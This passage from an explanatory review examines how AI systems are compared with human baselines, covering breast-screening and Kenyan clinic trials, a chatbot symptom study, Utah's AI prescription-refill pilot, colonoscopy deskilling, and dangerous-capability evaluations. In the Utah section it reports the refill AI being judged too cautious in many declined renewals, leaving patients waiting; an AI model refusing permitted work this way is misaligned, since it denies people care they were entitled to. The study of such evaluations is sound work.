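6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76) = 78.4%

About two thirds of the gain comes from finding more cancers at screening, and a third from fewer cancers appearing afterwards. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell which are which.

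Hospitals may also buy a newer version of the software than the one tested in the trial. In Norwegian screening data, the newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older version. Both versions gave their highest score to about 45% of interval cancers.

### The same software where one radiologist reads each scan

MASAI shows that AI can take over much of a second radiologist's work, but this doesn't apply in a country where only one radiologist reads each scan.

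Cutting two readings per woman by 44% leaves about 1.12 readings each, so roughly one woman in eight or nine still had two radiologists. If a country that now uses one reading per woman adopted the same rule, its radiologists would have about 12% more work.

The effect on detection would change too, because one radiologist is a weaker baseline than two. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a study of Danish records, the first radiologist to read a scan had a sensitivity of 63.7%, while double reading had 73.9%. A system that raised a single radiologist's sensitivity to 70% would clearly improve detection in a country with single reading, but would reduce it if it replaced double reading.

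In South Korea's national programme, one radiologist reads each mammogram. In a non-randomised study there, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without, an increase of 13.8%. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, one radiologist plus AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists. *Ten Years* combines these results with MASAI's into a single ratio, but sensibly advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions.

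### Fewer errors in Kenyan clinics, but no clear effect on patients

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues from Penda and OpenAI tested a tool called AI Consult. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to look at a red warning but can overrule it.

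Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, and the study covered almost 40,000 visits. Independent doctors read notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had the tool. In the main part of the study, clinicians with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These figures imply diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without AI and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without AI and 49% with it.

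Neither reduction was statistically significant in the first month, before managers began coaching clinicians to act on the warnings. The later result therefore measures the combined effect of the software and the coaching.

The raters judged visits from the clinicians' notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write more, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. In phone calls eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not significant, and only about 39% of patients answered.

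Patients' reports may not be a good measure of care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they got the drugs they wanted.

A larger test of patient outcomes followed almost immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda between April and July 2025 and analysed 9,347 patients. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. The AI group had 102 failures (2.2%) and the control group had 94 (2.0%).

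Those raw rates slightly favour the control group, but the adjusted result favours AI. The two groups had different mixes of clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group and only 9% of the control group. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Per 1,000 patients, the tool might prevent as many as 13 failures or cause as many as one.

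Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. It was also not a non-inferiority trial. The adjusted interval would fit inside a 20% margin like MASAI's, but researchers who choose a margin after seeing the results can always choose one that the system passes. The trial found no sign that the tool harmed patients, but Agweyu and colleagues rightly warn that this doesn't show that care with the tool is as safe as care without it. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

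The tool's advice was usually better than clinicians' responses to it. Expert reviewers judged 92% of 1,000 red warnings safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed only 20% of the warnings fully and 57% partly, and the reviewers thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases.

Penda's clinicians also set an unusually high baseline. Automatic reminders and other improvements had already raised their adherence to guidelines from 40%, the national level, to over 90%. The same tool might help more in an ordinary clinic, if the staff acted on its advice.

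### A model alone, a person with it and a person without it

Many people ask a chatbot about their symptoms before they see a health professional. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested whether this helps. The study gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

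The researchers also gave the same scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | about 45% | about 43% |

(The figures in the last row are estimates from the published comparisons between groups.)

Comparing the first row with the last suggests that the models are far better than the public at recognising illness. Comparing the second row with the last shows that giving people these models made them worse at recognising illness and no better at deciding what to do. The first two rows show how much of a model's ability can be lost in conversation. The second comparison is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to offer the public a chatbot, because the chatbot would replace an internet search.

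Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds or more of all conversations, but participants often didn't include it in their final answers. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

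Tests without people did not predict these failures. The models did well on medical exam questions, and better with simulated patients than with real participants. But the participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache may describe it better than someone reading about one. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now well behind the best available. Newer models may ask better questions, but higher scores in tests without people would not prove that they help people more.

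### "Better than no care"

Supporters of medical AI often argue that it need not match a doctor, because many patients can't get one. This argument is strong for patients who would otherwise have gone without care, but it fails for those who would have seen someone, and a service usually attracts both.

Suppose that among 1,000 people whose prescriptions are running out, 20 would be seriously harmed if they all went without the medicine, two if a clinician renewed the prescriptions, and four if an AI did. The AI's rate of serious harm is then a fifth of the rate without renewal and twice the clinician's rate. If 30% of the AI's users would otherwise have gone without the medicine and the rest would have seen a clinician, the AI reduces serious harm from 7.4 cases per 1,000 users to 4. If only 5% would have gone without, it increases serious harm from 2.9 cases to 4. The AI reduces harm overall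 only if that share is above about 11%.

Since January 2026, Utah has been trying out a service from the company Doctronic that uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. It excludes controlled drugs, injections and medicines that need regular laboratory tests. Medical Economics (2026) reports the argument in favor of the service, which is that a patient whose blood pressure medicine runs out three weeks before the next available appointment may miss doses, making a stroke more likely.

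The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites estimates that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. That figure is far too large to serve as the no-care baseline for Doctronic's refill service. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and that share includes people who can't afford the medicine. The memorandum also reports that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, but Doctronic's users have all had a prescription from a licensed provider, so they have had at least some access to care.

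The memorandum is stronger where it lists what the service might replace. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill based on dispensing records. Clinicians covering for a colleague often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for people they have never met. These are realistic status-quo baselines, but much weaker than a doctor who knows the patient. The Office concedes that these comparisons don't fully justify the service, because a pharmacist can talk to a patient in person and may remember them. It also acknowledges that nobody knows what kinds of patients choose to use the service.

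The results so far are inconclusive. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two approved. The sample was small, and there was no comparison with how often two physicians agree about renewals that a person has handled.

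In the other 28% of cases, the AI did not recommend renewal, and physicians thought it was too cautious in 31% of those. Each of these cases may have left a patient waiting for medicine, which is the harm the service is supposed to prevent.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. Seven months in, a physician was still checking every prescription renewal. The safety record is therefore for AI with a doctor's approval, much as Tesla's is for a car with a supervising driver. It will provide evidence about AI acting alone only in the later phases, when physicians check a sample of cases.

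In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the service to be suspended. The state has since begun an independent review and is also expanding the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covers pilots by Doctronic and three other companies, and reports that two large health systems have signed on.

An experiment could measure how many users would have gone without a renewal if the AI service had not been available. The state could pick 2,000 patients whose prescriptions are about to run out and invite a random half to use the service. Patients in both groups would keep their access to doctors. Researchers could then use pharmacy records to compare how each group renewed its medicines and how many days it went without them. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 invited patients use the AI, and their group has 150 fewer renewals through doctors and pharmacists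 than the other group. Then the AI has displaced existing care for three quarters of its users, and only a quarter would otherwise have gone without a renewal.

In Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the health law scholar Michelle Mello points out that patients who renew a prescription without seeing a doctor also miss a chance for preventive care. A trial should therefore record blood pressure checks, vaccinations and new diagnoses over the following year or two, as well as days without medicine.

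### When the human baseline moves

These comparisons all treat human ability as fixed, but it may change once people work with AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done *without* AI before and after four Polish centres introduced software that highlights possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

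The fall of six percentage points has a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If AI caused it, the most likely reason is that doctors who get used to a computer's prompts search less carefully without them.

But this was an observational comparison of two periods, with no group of centres that never used AI. Commentators pointed out that the centres' examinations rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, including those done with AI, and busier doctors may find less. The patients may also have differed. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, though it may be long enough for their habits to change.

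Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, also below the earlier rate of 28.4%. If the only change had been that doctors searched less carefully without the software, the rate with it should not have fallen. Either doctors also searched less carefully with it, or something else, such as workload, lowered both rates. A replication would need to follow centres with and without AI over the same period.

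Whatever the cause, the Polish figures show that AI can appear to help or harm depending on when the unaided baseline is measured. The percentage of examinations in which doctors using AI found adenomas was 2.9 points higher than for unaided doctors in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than for unaided doctors before AI arrived. Neither difference is statistically significant by itself, but a trial in which the same doctors worked with and without the software would measure only the first.

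The human baseline can also improve as clinicians use AI. At Penda, the share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the warnings, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those who couldn't. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes before the software flagged them. But because the software's own warnings were the measure, clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that didn't trigger them.

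Agweyu and colleagues tried to keep the baseline stable by randomising clinicians instead of patients, so that the control group would work without the tool. But a configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access. Penda had also given clinicians the tool before the trial, including during the study by Korom and colleagues, so some of the control group had probably already learned from it. No trial design can protect the baseline after a hospital gives the software to everyone. To find out whether its doctors are gaining or losing skill, a hospital would have to record how well they work before introducing the software and keep testing them without it.

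## Reviews of how human baselines are chosen and reported

Unlike researchers running clinical trials, developers who compare general-purpose AI models with people have no settled routine for describing the comparison group before they recruit it. Readers often can't tell from a published score who the people were. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 113 human baselines for such models in *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* and concluded that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure how people and models differ.

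Wei's team built a framework from research on measurement and AI evaluation, checked the baselines against it, and published it as a checklist. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, summarise the faults that such reviews have found: small or convenient samples, different test questions for people and models, and missing margins of error. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* draws on Wei's work for much of its advice on human baselines. Together they suggest these checks:

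| What to check | How a baseline goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Researchers recruit students or colleagues and call the result "human" |
| Sample size | A few people stand in for a whole profession |
| Instructions and format | People take a test designed for a model, in an awkward interface |
| Time, tools and incentives | People hurry, lack their usual tools or have no reason to try hard |
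| Equal test conditions | People answer a shortened test, or only questions in their own field |
| Uncertainty | The report gives an average without an interval |
| Reporting | A model scores "above human average", but nobody defines the humans |

Reviewers of medical comparisons found some of the same faults, and the RAVE checklist covers the equivalent problems in crash statistics.

Human and model scores on the same test may come from different sets of questions. On the science test GPQA, experts with PhDs answer 65% of the 448 questions correctly, according to Salaudeen and colleagues. Romero and colleagues give an expert score of about 70% for GPQA Diamond, a subset of the test. A developer who compared a model's Diamond score with the 65% would overstate the model's lead by about five points. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that even when the questions match, a high score mostly supports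 a claim about multiple-choice questions in three sciences, not about scientific reasoning in general.

### Five experts and a model

Suppose five specialists take a test and score 52%, 58%, 61%, 68% and 76%, an average of 63%. A model scores 71%, so its developer announces that it beats the average expert by eight points and outperforms 80% of experts.

The five scores have a standard deviation of 9.3 points. With so few people, the 95% margin for the average is

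2.78 × 9.3 ÷ √5 = 11.5 points

The average for all such specialists could therefore be anywhere from about 51% to 75%, which includes the model's 71%. The evidence that the model outperforms 80% of experts is even weaker. It outperformed four out of five specialists, which is compatible with it outperforming anywhere from 28% to 99% of all specialists.

If the model's score were exact, eight experts with the same average and spread would have been just enough to distinguish the eight-point lead from chance. Adding more experts would not help if they all came from one laboratory with an unusual speciality.

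### What developers must disclose under STREAM

STREAM has 28 criteria for the reports that developers publish about a model's dangerous capabilities. The criteria require a developer that uses a human baseline to describe the participants, their resources and how their test differed from the model's. The developer also has to give the margin of error for the participants' results, say how much time they were allowed and how much they spent, and explain what motivated them to do well.

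The developer must include all this in its own report, even if another group tested the people. STREAM gives an invented example of good reporting, in which 15 biologists have eight hours, internet access without AI, and $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. They average 62%, with an interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. The microbiologists among them score 71.2% on modifying pathogens and 58.3% on delivering them. A model that scored 65% on both topics would beat the panel's average but trail the microbiologists on modifying pathogens, their own subject.

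Sometimes a developer cannot make a useful human comparison because the law forbids it, it costs too much, or weaker models are already so far ahead of experts that another comparison would add no information. The developer then has to explain the omission and offer another reference point. A company with a less advanced model can compare it with a leading one. Others can ask a panel of experts which scores would worry them, ideally through several rounds of structured questions.

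These substitutes have their own problems. STREAM warns that if developers only compare each model with the last one, every step can look small while the absolute danger grows. Experts' thresholds are predictions about what a score would mean in practice, and they may not have been tested.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could satisfy every criterion with a badly designed test. The developer can also withhold hazardous details if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government institute, that publicly vouches for them. This exception is sensible for weapons research, but outside readers then have to rely on that body's judgement.

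### When beating the experts is bad news

In most of the comparisons so far, a developer wants its system to outperform people, but in tests of dangerous knowledge, a score above the experts' may be a warning. In April 2026 SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that the model exceeded all expert human scores on fixed tests of biology and biosecurity knowledge. That result is a reason for stronger safeguards. The model's results on longer practical tasks were strong but less conclusive.

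The human baseline a company prefers can depend on what it wants to claim about its model. Suppose a model scores 60% on a biology test, experts in a hurry score 50%, and experts with time and good tools score 70%. A company selling the model to laboratories would prefer to compare it with the hurried experts, while a company arguing that the model is safe to release would prefer the better-equipped ones. Evaluators therefore have reason to be wary of weak human baselines in claims of benefit and of unusually strong ones in claims that a model isn't dangerous.

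Developers' safety reports use several kinds of human baseline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview compares the model with experts on a virology test. The model scored 0.574, 2.6 times the experts' 0.221, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the card. The test involves answering questions about virology, not doing the laboratory work. The card also compares the model's result on a biology design task with percentiles of the US labour market, a comparison that depends on which workers took part.

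*Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) introduces an Anthropic benchmark whose human baseline comes from a small panel of experts. The benchmark measures research ability rather than danger. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* reports that up to five experts tried each task. At least one expert solved 76 of the tasks, which Anthropic classed as "human-solvable", and nobody solved another 23. Mythos Preview solved 82.6% of the human-solvable tasks.

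Counting "human-solvable" tasks can overstate what one expert can do. If five experts attempted all 99 tasks and only one solved each of the 76 solvable ones, the average expert would have solved 15% of the tasks. If all five solved all 76, the average would be 77%. The count is the same in both cases, so it cannot serve as an individual expert's score. Anthropic also acknowledges that the other 23 may be impossible or just very hard, and a larger panel might have solved some of them.

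Anthropic judged a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, against several levels of human expertise. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that the company already treated the model as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. It still had to decide whether the model could replace or substantially speed up expert researchers working on new ones. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, reports a consensus that the model could do most steps but left narrow gaps. Some people rated it a "knowledgeable specialist", but nobody rated it a "world-leading expert". Anthropic concluded, without great confidence, that the model made too many hard-to-catch mistakes to reach the expert threshold, and released it with heavy biological safeguards.

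Moving the baseline from novices to experts makes sense here because the two baselines concern different threats. However, these levels depend on judgement and are harder to check than a test score.

When the concern is that AI could help a novice cause harm, the right baseline is what the novice could do without it, usually by searching the internet, rather than what an expert could do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices who had access to language models with novices who had only the internet. They worked on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to the models substantially improved novices' results, and novices with access outperformed experts on some tasks. All the tasks were done on computers, so the study doesn't show how well the same novices would work in a laboratory.

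### Testing people and AI together

Some researchers want comparisons of this kind to become normal for useful tasks as well. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that contests between a model and a person encourage developers to build replacements for workers. Such contests also don't reward asking good questions or admitting uncertainty. Kulveit and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that a more accurate AI can make a team worse if people can't predict when it will fail.

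Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, applies the idea to laboratory safety. Other researchers had judged models unsafe for laboratories because they identified fewer than 70% of hazards. Radpour replies that even a model at 70% could help a person who notices 80%, provided they miss different things. How much it helps depends on how they work together:

| How the person and the AI work | Hazards caught |
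|---|---|
| Person alone | 80% |
| They miss hazards independently, and the person acts on every correct warning | 94% |
| The same, but the person ignores half the warnings about hazards they had missed | 87% |
| The AI catches nothing that the person missed | 80% |
| The person stops looking and relies on the AI | 70% |

The 94% comes from multiplying the two miss rates (0.2 × 0.3 = 6%) and subtracting the result from 100%. Radpour acknowledges that shared errors and over-reliance can undo the gain, but is too optimistic in treating false alarms as a minor nuisance. People who get many needless warnings start to ignore them, and the Kenyan clinicians described earlier fully followed only a fifth of their red warnings even though most were sound.

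The main argument against testing people and AI together is cost. Kulveit and colleagues propose testing the model alone first, then with simulated users, and with real people only when the model is close to deployment. They accept that simulated users underrepresent fatigue, bias and emotion. In the British study of medical chatbots, the models did better with simulated patients than with real participants, so simulations can make a tool look more helpful than it is.

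Team results may also go out of date quickly, since a new model changes both the advice and how people respond to it. They also don't show how safe a driverless car is, and Kulveit and colleagues agree that such a car needs testing by itself. An employer deciding whether to remove a worker needs results for the worker alone, the worker with AI and the AI alone. Without the result for the worker with AI, it may replace someone who would have done better using the AI than either would alone.

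### One scale instead of one "human level"

Romero and colleagues want to replace the single "human level" with scales based on how many people in the world could do a task:

difficulty level = −log₁₀(share of the world's population who would succeed)

Each question is rated on 18 kinds of demand, such as attention, knowledge and reasoning. A question that one person in ten could answer is at level 1, and one that only one in a hundred could answer is at level 2. A model could then be at level 4 for knowledge and level 1 for attention, which is more informative than calling it "superhuman" because its average score was higher than that of some students.

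Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate worldwide success rates from the results of existing school and reasoning tests, because nobody has given all these questions to a representative sample of the world's population. To check the method, they had the models predict a whole sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as women or younger people.

The method worked well on ICAR, a set of reasoning tests, where its predictions correlated with the true results at above 0.92. On TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for schoolchildren, the correlation was only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 when the subgroup's results were used without adjustment. The language models therefore made the estimates worse on the test where differences between countries mattered most, which is a serious problem for a method meant to represent the world.

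The steps on the scales are also uneven. The researchers estimate that each extra level of difficulty divides the share of people who succeed by about 17 on the attention scale but hardly changes it on the comprehension scale. They propose recalibrating the scales, but levels that barely affect success may also need new questions.

The world's population is a useful reference for describing a system's abilities, but it is rarely the group that the system replaces. Even a perfect scale based on that population would therefore not establish that a system is safer than the people it replaces. For example, software could read mammograms better than 99% of humanity and still be worse than every radiologist.

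### Safety cases that compare

A *safety case* is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In a comparative safety case, the developer argues that the system is no worse than what it replaces. This is useful when there is no agreed right answer to measure against, and it forces the developer to name the alternative. But Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* and found that such arguments often lack a numerical threshold or any account of how safe the old system was.

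Lee and colleagues' worked example concerns government tenders. Two people normally score each supplier's bid independently and then settle their differences. In a pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them. On 200 synthetic tenders, the inconsistency rate was 3.0% for two people and 2.8% for a person and the AI. They cite this result to support the claim that the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one.

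The difference of 0.2 percentage points is much too small to support that claim. Lee and colleagues mention confidence intervals but don't print one for the difference. If the percentages are shares of the 200 tenders, its standard error is

√[(0.028 × 0.972 + 0.030 × 0.970) ÷ 200] = 1.7 points

The 95% interval then runs from 3.5 points better to 3.1 points worse, so the AI could have doubled the inconsistency. Because both pairs reviewed the same tenders, a paired analysis might narrow this range. Since 2.8% of 200 is not a whole number of tenders, the percentages may instead measure something like the average gap between scores, in which case readers would need to know how much the gaps varied.

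Lee and colleagues also set a limit of 5% on inconsistency, but they compare it with the new process's rate of 2.8% rather than with the difference between the two processes. A rate below 5% may be tolerable, if 5% is, but it doesn't show that the new process is no more inconsistent than the old one. Allowing a difference of five percentage points wouldn't solve this, because a process with 8% inconsistency could then count as "no worse" than one with 3%. If the margin were one point and there were no real difference between the processes, each pair would need to review roughly 4,600 tenders to have an 80% chance of passing.

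Consistency with human reviewers doesn't measure fairness. Suppose reviewers approve 60 of 100 bids from large firms and 40 of 100 equally good bids from small firms. An AI that copied them exactly would pass the consistency test with the same 20-point bias. An AI that treated the small firms fairly and approved 60 of their bids would disagree with the reviewers on at least 20 of the 200 bids, or 10%, and fail the test's 5% limit.

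Lee and colleagues list "fairness deviation" as one of their measures but give no figure for it. A direct test would resemble a correspondence study. Both pairs of reviewers would score matched bids that differ only in the supplier's name, size or region, and the researchers would compare the gaps in scores. With synthetic tenders, researchers could also plant faults, such as a missing compulsory document, and count how many each pair finds, so that at least part of the job would have a known right answer.

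Software updates can also lead to weak comparisons. In Lee and colleagues' template for systems that keep changing, a developer can argue that a new version is safe because it shows no statistically significant decline from the last one. With 200 cases, a test would miss a rise in errors from 3% to 6% about 70% of the time. The developer should set a margin in advance, as in the breast-screening trials, and keep the original human process as the baseline.
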